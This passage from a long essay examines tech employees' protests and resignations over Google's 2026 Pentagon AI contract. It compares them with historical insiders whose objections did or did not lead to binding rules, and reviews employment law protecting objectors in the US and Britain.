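Turner had spent the previous months on a different approach. Google had ignored a large petition about its sales to immigration agencies, so he had little faith in another. He also doubted the company would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. AI teams depend on a few stars, and he reasoned that if ten of them, or perhaps just one, were ready to leave, Pichai would have a business reason to listen.

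Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and had publicly criticised immigration agents. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to show Dean that he had support. Several senior employees signalled that they would take a stand if Dean did. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for.

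He was careful not to let the plan depend on a bigger group. If it required several star employees to threaten to leave together, Google could offer a few of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest might back down.

In March 2026 Dean was the only top Google executive to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had lunch with him the following week and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never gave Turner an answer. Senior managers kept telling him that Google would not accept such terms, but he later learned from a group chat that Google had accepted them.

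Turner left on 9 June. He thinks Dean could have stopped the deal, and guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because Turner believes such a threat would have produced at least some binding limits in the contract. This inference is weak, since Dean may have made the threat and failed, or the Pentagon may have refused any limits Google requested. Dean had left Google by August 2026, but he has given no public sign that the deal was the reason. Nobody knows what effect his resignation would have had in April.

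An engineer who is hard to replace has power only if she is willing to use it. People like Dean can easily afford to leave, but money, friends and decades of work at the company also give them more reason to stay than anyone else has. They can reasonably tell themselves that they do more good inside. Turner objects that the executives who stayed achieved nothing by staying, since the deal contained no binding concession to those who had raised ethical concerns. He acknowledges that Google's ethics review apparently kept it from bidding for a drone contract, which suggests that some insiders do influence some projects.

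Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and that xAI would have supplied its own model anyway. He hoped that a second refusal, after Anthropic's, would encourage the rest of the industry to resist. His plan depended on Dean acting, Pichai listening and several competitors following. He now concludes that society cannot rely on people with ethical motives to hold their position, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

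#### Liguori and the others who left

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, so she had no military project to refuse. When she joined in 2023, she knew nothing about Nimbus. She followed the war in Gaza while on maternity leave, and when she returned in August 2025 she wrote to her team about the contract. Breese reports that a senior manager would not let her raise the subject at a team meeting, and that she posted news articles in internal channels instead. Liguori says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on aggressive language.

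Liguori signed the April letter. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*), and formally resigned on 20 October. By then her objections went beyond particular contracts. She wrote to colleagues that racing to deploy general-purpose AI in today's society would do net harm, and that she had stopped believing in its promised benefits.

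Google lost some research on power grids when she resigned, but that loss is unlikely to affect the Pentagon. She had more effect by speaking publicly, despite a contract clause that forbade her to criticise the company. Google soon told its British staff that it would not enforce the clause.

In June, René Mayrhofer, a Google director, also resigned over the military contracts, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and to know little about that use. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to.

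Google has not given up the contract. It replied that it reviews every public-sector contract by a consistent process, follows its AI principles and acceptable-use policy, gives employees safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same BBC report.

### Counting the protests

The Maven and Dragonfly protests are famous partly because they succeeded, so they may make protest in general look more effective than it is. Two studies counted a broader set of protests.

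Boag and colleagues used an archive of news reports about technology workers to classify 150 collective actions over ethical issues up to 2021. Nearly half (73) were letters or petitions. Only 11 were protest strikes, and none of the strikes involved a majority of a company's workers. In 2017 and 2018, protests by just 1 to 3 per cent of a company's staff sometimes won by attracting bad publicity for the company. After that, Boag and colleagues argue, companies learned that an open letter does them little harm if they wait for the press to lose interest.

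The 153 actions Abdalla counted at Google and Microsoft include some that people took alone, such as resigning or leaking documents. Before 2015 most were lawsuits and leaks. Petitions then became common, and public protests and resignations began to appear. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and has fallen since, and Google's employees acted more often than Microsoft's. Only 22 of the 153 actions were about war and the treatment of Palestinians, compared with 43 about pay, benefits and other working conditions.

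The decline may not be real, because Abdalla's figures come from American newspapers, whose editors may have lost interest in the subject. A crackdown by employers could also explain the fall. Only about 40 per cent of the actions appear in both Abdalla's list and the archive that Boag and colleagues used, so each source misses many. The count also stops in March 2025, a year before the Pentagon letter.

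Neither study can show how often protest succeeds. The archive lists single actions rather than whole campaigns and often leaves out how many people took part. It also can't show later reversals. Boag and colleagues reasonably described the Maven protest as a success in 2022, but less than three years later Google withdrew the promises it had made.

### What protest achieved

Employees who defend protest can fairly answer that a victory doesn't have to be permanent to be worth having. The 2018 campaign kept one of the world's strongest AI companies away from weapons work for years. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven under pressure from its staff. The legal brief that Dean and other employees signed added to their worries. Google signed with the Pentagon two months after OpenAI did, and the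 reputation of its workforce may be part of the reason for the delay.

Employees who protested also revealed things that Google had not told the public. Outsiders knew little about Google's part in Maven until employees objected, and Dragonfly was a secret even from most of the staff. Congress could question Google about Dragonfly only because the project had become known. In 2026 employees had less to reveal, because news of the likely deal had leaked before they wrote to Pichai.

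Protest can also set a standard for a whole industry. Before the Never Again pledge of December 2016, Twitter was the only large technology company to have publicly opposed a registry of Muslims. Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and several others made similar commitments afterwards, according to Boag and colleagues. The Trump administration never pursued the registry. It might have dropped the idea anyway, but it would have had trouble finding a well-known company to build one. The protesters came close to meeting the sixth condition by pressing rival companies at the same time as their own employers.

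In the largest protest at Google, more than 20,000 employees walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Within months, Google stopped forcing employees to settle disputes by private arbitration. Rivals such as Palantir could not undo that concession, because they don't control how Google treats its staff. Protest over products is harder because the people at risk are outside the company, and if Google drops a product, another company can harm them in the same way.

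### Why it achieved less in 2026

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven in 2018, told Beatrice Nolan that Google's staff had lost influence for two reasons. The first is that layoffs and cost-cutting have made tech workers less secure, and employers think AI may be able to replace some of them. The second is that Google learned from Maven to restrict discussion among its employees. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for protesters to reach one another.

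Both explanations are plausible but incomplete. Layoffs do little to weaken the top researchers, whom every AI company wants to hire, yet Google signed the deal despite their objections too. Closed forums make it harder to gather signatures, but Turner got 250 in a day or two, partly by writing privately to people who had put a heart under his messages in a DeepMind discussion channel.

Google could also point out that its refusal would not have left the military without AI, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms. But the military had other willing suppliers in 2018 too, when Amazon and Microsoft were eager for Pentagon contracts, and Google still gave in to its employees' protest. Executives can more easily describe the terms as normal, though, now that so many rivals have signed.

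The bigger change is probably that Google had more to lose by conceding in 2026. In 2018 it had to give up $9 million and a chance at JEDI, and the government did not punish it. By 2026 the Pentagon had just labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. By McAlevey's rule, the staff would have needed far more power than in 2018 to get the same result, and they probably had less.

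OpenAI's experience suggests that protest could still win something under those conditions. Its Pentagon deal led to staff dissent and at least one senior resignation, and some customers began to boycott ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The public paid less attention to the protest at Google, and employees there had to press their case largely on their own.

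## Historical comparisons: when an insider's refusal led to a binding rule

Google was able to drop its weapons pledge in 2025 because the pledge was voluntary. A law would have been harder to undo, and it would also have applied to Palantir and OpenAI. Insiders elsewhere have objected to things that the law later restricted, and five such cases are documented well enough to compare.

| Case | What the insider did | What happened at once | Binding rule |
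|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid, 1970 | Two employees campaigned against sales for South African passbooks | Polaroid limited its sales and fired both | Export ban in 1978, sanctions act in 1986 |
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | One physicist left and others petitioned | The work went on | Civilian control in 1946, test ban in 1963 |
| Vichy France, 1940–44 | The head of statistics stalled a count of Jews | The count ran years late | None that came from his obstruction |
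| Tuskegee, 1966–72 | A health worker complained, then went to the press | His superiors reprimanded him | National Research Act in 1974 |
| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | A drug reviewer withheld approval | The drug stayed off the American market | Drug Amendments in 1962 |

The dates don't prove that any of these people caused the rule that followed. Most were not conscientious objectors in the strict sense, and only the physicist, Joseph Rotblat, simply stopped work.

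### Polaroid and the passbooks

In September 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid, and Ken Williams, a company photographer, saw a mock-up of a South African identity card on a bulletin board at work. Neither had known that Polaroid did business in South Africa. They spent two weeks reading about the country in a library, Ramirez writes in *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In Apartheid South Africa*. They learned that Black South Africans had to carry passbooks, which recorded where they could live and work, and that the passbook photographs were taken with Polaroid equipment. The company's ID-2 system fitted in a suitcase and produced two colour portraits in 60 seconds, so officials could put one in the passbook and keep the other on file.

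Hunter mixed developing chemicals for film that anyone might buy, so she had no passbook work to refuse. Her position was much like that of an engineer who trains a general-purpose AI model. She and Williams campaigned instead. When Williams spoke to an executive on 1 October, managers first said they did not know whether Polaroid was in South Africa, then said any business there was small. The pair founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and put up flyers around the company. More than 200 people, mostly employees, came to a rally. Three weeks after Williams's meeting, Polaroid announced that it would stop selling products that South Africa might use for apartheid, according to *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970).

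The movement wanted Polaroid to leave South Africa entirely and called for a boycott. Polaroid replied that it could do more against apartheid by staying (Facing History, *What Is Ethical?*). In what became known as the Polaroid experiment, it banned all sales to the South African government and promised better pay and training at its distributors (African Activist Archive, *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*). By early 1971 it had also fired Williams and Hunter (Thompson, *The Labour of Solidarity*).

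Polaroid's distributor, Frank & Hirsch, broke the ban by delivering film to government agencies in unmarked cartons and billing them through a drugstore in Johannesburg. The activist magazine Southern Africa reported in 1978 that Indrus Naidoo, who worked at the distributor, had arranged for a copy of a delivery note for the passbook bureau to be sent to the United States in October 1975. The Boston Globe did not run the story until November 1977. According to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*, Polaroid then cut its ties with South Africa within days, becoming the first major American company to leave for political reasons.

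The 1970 protest won a promise that Polaroid broke, but the promise was still useful seven years later because the Globe could show that Polaroid had broken it. Polaroid also had little money to lose by leaving South Africa, where Thompson puts its profits at about $300,000 a year.

The people who carried passbooks gained very little. Polaroid did not tell its distributors in other countries to stop selling to South Africa. Kodak, another film maker, did not announce its departure until 1986, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kodak to Leave S. Africa, Stop Selling Products There*. Polaroid's experiment may also have helped other companies stay. *Southern Africa* reported that the State Department recommended it to more than 350 American corporations, and that 12 multinationals modelled a statement of principles on it in 1977.

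The first American rule probably had far more to do with events in South Africa than with film. Police shot schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976, and the activist Steve Biko died in custody in September 1977. On 4 November 1977, before the Globe's story, the United Nations made its voluntary arms embargo on South Africa mandatory. The US Commerce Department soon banned the export of anything that the seller knew, or had reason to know, was for the South African military or police (*United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa*, 1979).

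The passbook bureau belonged to neither the military nor the police, so the ban did not cover it. *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa* (Conrad, 1982) describes many other gaps. Conrad worked for a Quaker organisation that opposed the sales, but part of his evidence came from the government's own files. An American diplomat wrote in 1979 that most US firms had kept selling by switching to components made abroad. South Africa's central purchasing board bought for several departments and could hide which one would use a machine. Modern export controls face the same difficulty. In some cases no American company was involved. IBM reportedly bid to run the computers behind the Black pass system and lost to ICL, a British firm.

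The Reagan administration loosened the ban in March 1982. Three years later, as Congress prepared its own sanctions, Reagan prohibited several kinds of transactions with South Africa, including supplying computers to the authorities that ran the passbooks (White House, 1985). This prohibition came 15 years after Hunter saw the card on the bulletin board. Congress passed wider sanctions over Reagan's veto in October 1986, a few months after South Africa had abolished the passbooks.

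The workers' movement was among the first to direct American opposition to apartheid at a particular company, so it can claim some credit for the 1986 act, though nobody can say how much. The rules came late and had many loopholes, but no company could exempt itself from them. Controls on exports to the South African military and police, which varied in strictness, lasted until June 1994. The US government lifted them because South Africa had an elected, nonracial government, according to the Federal Register (1994).

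### Leaving Los Alamos

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, his own version of events, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

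The intelligence chief at Los Alamos made it hard for anyone to follow Rotblat's example. He had a file that accused Rotblat of spying, and although he conceded that it was worthless, he forbade Rotblat to tell anybody why he was leaving. The cover story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. The project tested its first bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left.

Rotblat later learned from colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others believed the bomb would save American lives, or feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no scruples about it and were content to let other people decide.

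Even Rotblat may not have left purely on moral grounds. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. But Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with them over French scientists, and it suited the head of the British mission to be rid of members who were not British. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Wellerstein doesn't doubt Rotblat's convictions, and both accounts could be true, but the bomb did not depend on him in either case.

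Some of the scientists who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a group in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which proposed a demonstration over an uninhabited area (La Radioactivité, *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*) and warned of an arms race. The war secretary's advisers found it unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did not send it on until August, and an assistant in Washington then filed it as secret, so Truman never saw it. The signers could not take their petition to the newspapers, as Google's employees could in 2018, and officials lost nothing by ignoring it.

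The scientists gained influence once the bomb was public knowledge. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes objections from many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories. Critics argued that the bill gave the military too much power. The scientists opened a small office in Washington with one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists trade unions, the Farm Bureau and the League of Women Voters as their allies. Congress dropped the bill, and in August 1946 Truman signed an act that put a civilian commission in charge.

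The act passed quickly, and it probably would not have passed without the insiders. But it settled who would control the bomb and did not prevent the arms race that the Chicago group had worried about. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Rotblat helped start the Pugwash conferences in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. By then governments had strong reasons of their own to act, including public alarm about fallout and the Cuban missile crisis. The scientists helped as advisers and campaigners, not by refusing to work, and neither treaty made the countries that already had bombs give them up.

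### Carmille's punched cards

René Carmille, a French army comptroller, stayed in his post and obstructed from inside. From 1940 he ran the statistical service of the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany. His offices recorded information about the population on punched cards that machines could sort. Marginal Revolution's *Hacking the Nazis* (2017) repeats the popular version of his story, in which he was an early hacker who corrupted the data that the Nazis wanted for finding Jews. He supposedly set the machines never to punch column 11, which would have recorded who was Jewish.

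La Jaune et la Rouge (2020), the alumni magazine of the engineering school where Carmille studied, makes a more modest claim. Vichy's commission for Jewish affairs gave his offices about 110,000 forms to process, and Carmille gave spoken instructions to delay the work. After three years the offices had produced only an anonymous statistical table, still unfinished when he was arrested in February 1944. The magazine adds that the answers to question 11 were used only to excuse some young men, who had declared themselves Jewish, from compulsory youth camps.

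Carmille's other projects helped the regime. He invented a 13-digit number for every person in France, and a 1941 version of the code used different first digits for Jewish and non-Jewish colonial subjects. His service helped draft a law that made people report every change of address, which became one of Vichy's most efficient tools of repression. The service also checked applications for a new national identity card. In August 1943, Jews in the Paris area were among the first to receive the card, and theirs were stamped "Juif".

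His secret reason for collecting so much was that he hoped to call up an army of 300,000 men against the Germans and needed to know where former soldiers lived. The plan collapsed when Germany occupied southern France in November 1942, but the files survived. His service also held up the identity card for months. According to the correspondence, much of that delay came from conscientious clerks correcting thousands of mistakes on the forms, rather than from resistance.

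Carmille died in Dachau, and nobody knows how many people he saved. The Paris police compiled their own card index of Jews in 1940 and used it for the mass arrests of July 1942, so they did not need his machines. A working national register might still have identified people whom the police missed, especially in the south.

Carmille's obstruction worked only while his superiors did not notice it, so it could hardly have led to a rule. After the war, France kept the number he had invented. In 1974 Le Monde revealed a plan to use it to link government files, and the scandal led to a 1978 law that set up a data-protection authority and required the government to consult that authority before using the number in new files. The law put a binding limit on the number's use, but Carmille's sabotage did not contribute to it.

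### Tuskegee and the review boards

Peter Buxtun traced sexually transmitted infections for the US Public Health Service in San Francisco. He overheard a colleague in his clinic's coffee room talking about a study in Alabama, as The American Israelite recounts in *Peter Buxtun, whistleblower who compared Tuskegee syphilis study to Nazi atrocities*. Since 1932 the Service had been watching what syphilis did to about 400 Black men, and it kept withholding treatment after penicillin became available. Buxtun had no part in the study, so he could not refuse to work on it, and others were willing to do the work. The Standard's *Syphilis study whistleblower Peter Buxtun dies at 86* quotes an official at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) who said half a century later that the American medical community had "completely accepted" the study.

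Buxtun complained to the CDC in 1966. The next year officials called him to a meeting in Atlanta and berated him for impertinence, according to Alabama Public Radio (2024). In 1969 the agency asked a panel made up mostly of doctors whether to end the study, and the panel advised continuing it. Buxtun left for law school. In 1972 he gave documents to a reporter he knew at the Associated Press, who passed them to her colleague Jean Heller. Her story appeared on 25 July, and the study ended that year. A lawsuit later won the men and their families $10 million.

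The officials who received Buxtun's complaint were running the study, and they could delay acting on it for six years. After newspapers reported the story, they could not put Congress off so easily. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking federal health money for research on people to have a review board. Such a board can refuse to let a study begin, and the researcher cannot get around that decision by finding a more willing assistant.

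The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* attributes lasting reform to Buxtun's revelations and several other research scandals of the time. The Public Health Service had also begun in 1966 to require committee review of experiments at the institutions it funded, though it did not apply that rule to its own study in Alabama. Without Buxtun, some version of the review boards would probably have spread anyway. The study would have been much less likely to stop in 1972, because the agency had already considered stopping it and decided not to.

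### Thalidomide

Frances Kelsey reviewed new drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of her first assignments was thalidomide, a sedative that the drug company Merrell wanted to sell. Canada and 20 other countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, and Merrell regarded American approval as a formality.

The law was weaker than it is now. A company had to show that a drug was safe, but not that it worked, and it could start selling after sixty days if the FDA had not objected. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Kelsey was one of only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers. At the end of the sixty days she asked Merrell for better evidence, and she kept asking. A Merrell executive responded with telephone calls, letters and visits (UChicago Medicine, *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*).

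At first, Kelsey thought only that Merrell had not proved thalidomide safe, not that the drug was dangerous. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application. More than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities. Some births in the United States were also affected, because a company could hand out an unapproved drug for testing. *The Woman Who Said No 50 Times* (2026), a blog post by markitmarkit, reports that 2.5 million tablets were sent to doctors and 17 births were affected.

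The new law came quickly because most of it was already in a drug bill pending in Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver, the bill's sponsor, had been investigating the industry for years. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* acknowledges that the near-disaster helped the bill pass, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA missed its deadline. But Kelsey had already kept the drug out of American pharmacies under the old law.

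### Withdrawing labour and withholding permission

Polaroid could go on selling film even if Hunter stopped mixing chemicals. Merrell could not lawfully sell thalidomide without FDA clearance, however many chemists were willing to make the pills. This difference matters more than either woman's bravery or stubbornness.

Kelsey also had to prove much less than an objecting engineer does. The engineer has to persuade her managers that a system will do harm, usually before anyone has used it, while Merrell had to persuade Kelsey that its drug would not do harm. A lack of good evidence on both sides would therefore defeat the engineer but not Kelsey. The law also made Merrell send Kelsey its data, whereas Hunter and Williams spent their evenings in a library to find out what their employer was doing. Nobody fired Kelsey for refusing, and Kennedy gave her a medal.

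Her decision also covered every other seller, because any company that wanted to market thalidomide in the United States would have needed the same approval. No rival could take over the work as Palantir did with Maven. But her decision applied only in the United States, and West Germans were taking a million doses a day in 1960.

Defenders of individual conscience can fairly cite Kelsey. FDA reviewers often approved applications that rested on careless tests, and Canadian officials had approved thalidomide. A reviewer who wanted to avoid conflict would not have used the legal power to refuse it. That is a good argument for hiring people like Kelsey, but Buxtun's case suggests that they also need authority. He seems to have been just as stubborn, and he made no progress for six years because he had no authority over the study.

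Requiring permission can also harm people. Critics of the 1962 law have long argued that it delays patients' access to useful drugs, and the harm done by an overly cautious reviewer can go unreported.

Requiring permission also helps only if the body that grants it does not want the project itself. The FDA had no stake in thalidomide. At Tuskegee the health authority was running the experiment, and in wartime Washington and Vichy the officials who could have refused had ordered the work. A police force that wants face matching, or an army that wants a targeting system, has a similar conflict of interest if it also decides what is allowed.

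A British case from 1976 shows that export licensing can achieve little when the government is content with the sale. An employee of the electronics company Marconi refused on grounds of conscience to work on radio equipment for South Africa's armaments board. His refusal made the contract public, and within months the foreign secretary imposed binding export controls on that type of equipment. The government then investigated, decided that the sale did not breach its undertakings on the arms embargo, and let it go ahead.

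### Objections that left no record

The details of the Marconi case come from a letter to a minister by Abdul Minty of the Anti-Apartheid Movement, who wrote that campaigners had been "fortunate" to hear of the contract. He had no doubt that there were many similar contracts the public didn't know about. There must also be many refusals the public doesn't know about. Wellerstein notes that Rotblat's story was not on the public record until he published it in 1985. By then, Rotblat had been a prominent campaigner for decades. A technician who left Los Alamos for the same reason and went home to teach school would be unknown today.

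Historians could badly overestimate how often insiders' objections lead to rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 insiders object and 10 of the objections lead to a rule. Historians hear of all 10, because people ask where rules came from, but of only one in 50 failures, or about 20. They would then know of 30 cases and conclude that a third of objections succeed, when the true figure is 1 per cent.

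Some successes also go unrecorded. A manager who quietly drops an idea after an engineer complains has no reason to announce it, and most drugs that a regulator rejects never go on sale anywhere, so nobody learns what they would have done. Thalidomide is unusual because other countries sold the same pill, with very different results. The other four cases offer no such comparison, so thalidomide is the best evidence of the five that one person's decision prevented harm.

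The five cases are therefore a poor guide to how often objections succeed. Officials and lawyers also gave early warnings in the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals, and the public learned of many of those warnings only because investigators later looked for them. The five cases are a better guide to how objections succeed, because accounts of famous successes should, if anything, exaggerate what the insider achieved alone. Yet only Kelsey stopped a project without the involvement of a newspaper, a legislature or a foreign government.

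## Legal protection for employees who refuse or report

Frances Kelsey's job was to refuse approval when the evidence was poor, so Merrell could not have her removed for doing so. An engineer who refuses her manager's request has no such protection unless another law provides it. Legal protection could help most with the second of the six conditions, the cost of refusing. If companies may not dismiss objectors, employees without savings can afford to object too.

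### Refusing alone in the United States

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason or none unless a contract or a law forbids it. An engineer who refuses to build a face-matching system is therefore protected only if one of these exceptions applies.

In 1975 Grace Pierce was the only physician on a team at the drug company Ortho that was developing a liquid diarrhoea medicine for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety was then in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original, apparently on instructions from the marketing division. She objected that the work would violate her Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took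 her off the project and asked her to choose another, which she saw as a demotion. She resigned and sued Ortho.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey created an exception to at-will employment but ruled that Pierce did not qualify for it. Under this exception, an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from a statute, a regulation, a judicial decision or sometimes a professional code of ethics, but not from personal morals. The majority predicted chaos if a single doctor could decide, according to her conscience, whether research continued, and added that her colleagues and employer might in good conscience disagree.

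The majority also reasoned that Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing her work, because Ortho needed the FDA's approval to test the drug on patients. That reasoning is fair when a regulator will check the work later. In most of the United States, no agency has to approve a face matcher before the police use it, so the engineer's refusal may matter more than Pierce's did. But the exception protects her best when the law already forbids what she refuses to do, and if legislators have written no rule about face matching, she has no mandate to cite.

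New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act, passed in 1986, has a similar limit despite its name. It covers employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal, fraudulent or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on matters such as health and safety. Some other states had refused to create even Pierce's exception.

Religious objectors have a stronger claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate a worker's religion unless this would cause the business undue hardship. The statute's definition of religion, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds Employee’s Right to Religious Accommodation*, covers "all aspects of religious observance and practice, as well as belief". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, also counts moral beliefs that a person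 holds as strongly as others hold religious ones, but not political or social philosophies. A Quaker engineer who refuses all weapons work probably qualifies, but one who objects to a particular face matcher because they expect the police to misuse it probably doesn't, for much the same reason that the objectors to the Vietnam War lost in *Gillette*.

Employers used to escape this duty easily because the Supreme Court appeared to say in 1977 that anything above a trivial cost was an undue hardship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). The Court set a stricter standard in 2023, in the case of a postal worker who would not work on Sundays. An employer that denies a request must now show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business", according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Redefines “Undue Hardship” when Addressing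 Religious Accommodation Requests* (2023).

That test gives employees the most protection when their refusal is least likely to stop the work. Suppose 50 engineers at a company could write the face matcher and one of them refuses on religious grounds. Giving the task to a colleague costs almost nothing, so the company probably has to do it. If she is the only person who can write it, the company may lose the whole contract and can argue that this is a substantial cost.

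Even a complete legal victory may only help the objector. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit his job at an Indiana foundry after it moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits, but no one had asked the Court to stop the foundry from making turrets.

### Refusing as a group

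Employees who act together can turn to the National Labor Relations Act, which protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection" even in companies without a union. The Act does not cover managers or supervisors. It also generally does not protect employees who refuse one task while being paid for the rest of their work, because the law treats this as a partial strike. Strict conscientious objection is therefore generally unprotected, even when a whole team does it.

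Employees have more protection when they protest about their own working lives. Google fired several activists in 2019, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, took up their case. Fortune (2021) reported that the charges included firing people for protesting against Google's relationship with the US border agency. Google settled with one of them, Laurence Berland, in 2021 and with four more in March 2022, so no judge decided whether employees may protest against a customer. One of the four, Kathryn Spiers, was only partly pleased. "There is no real recourse," she said, arguing that Google can fire anyone if it is willing to fight in court (quoted in Masmoudi, 2022, *Today's News & Commentary*).

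In April 2024, Google fired or suspended about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. The workers complained to the NLRB on 29 April and asked for their jobs back. According to Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*, they called the protest "peaceful, non-disruptive" and directly connected to their working conditions. Google said the people it fired had disrupted its offices. In May 2026, the NLRB's docket for *Google, LLC* (2024) still listed a charge dated 29 April 2024, alleging retaliation for concerted activity, as open and without a ruling. Even if the workers win, they will have waited more than two years.

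In May 2024, Microsoft employees petitioned the company to end its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Months later, two of them organised a walkout, vigil, speaker series and fundraiser at its headquarters, and Microsoft fired them, as Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026) recounts. The two now look likely to lose their case, because lawyers in the NLRB's Division of Advice concluded in a July 2026 memo that the firings were lawful. They reasoned that the protest aimed to cut Microsoft's ties with Israel, raise awareness of Gaza and collect money for aid, not to improve anyone's working conditions.

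The memo is legal advice, not a ruling, but the board itself reached a similar conclusion in August. It held that Whole Foods could forbid "Black Lives Matter" clothing during working time, because nobody had shown that employees wore it to improve their conditions of employment, according to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees from Wearing 'Black Lives Matter'* (2026). A McCarter & English lawyer says in the firm's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* that such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently.

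Employers can reasonably say that Congress wrote a labour law, not a general right to free speech at work. Redmond (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, takes the memo to mean that protests over social causes unrelated to the workplace do not get blanket protection. But the rule has the odd result that the Act protects engineers who protest that building the face matcher will mean unpaid overtime, and probably does not protect those who protest on behalf of the people in the custody photographs.

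Some engineers cannot use the NLRB at all. The National Mediation Board, which handles labour disputes at railways and airlines, decided that SpaceX fell under its jurisdiction, and the NLRB then dismissed a case brought by engineers SpaceX had fired, according to Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*. SpaceX also owns xAI, so the people who build Grok may face the same obstacle.

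### Belief in Britain and conscience in Germany

British law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, said the company had made him redundant because of his beliefs about climate change. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal ruled that such a belief could qualify for protection and set five tests. The person must genuinely hold the belief. It must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life. It must be cogent, serious and important. It must also be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights.

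Engineers may have trouble meeting the second test. A pacifist would refuse to build a weapon whatever its test results, but an engineer who objects to a face matcher because it makes too many errors with Black women would presumably change her mind if it stopped making them. A tribunal may call her objection an opinion, so she would do better to argue from a belief in racial equality. A belief based partly on evidence can still qualify, as Nicholson's did, which rested partly on science.

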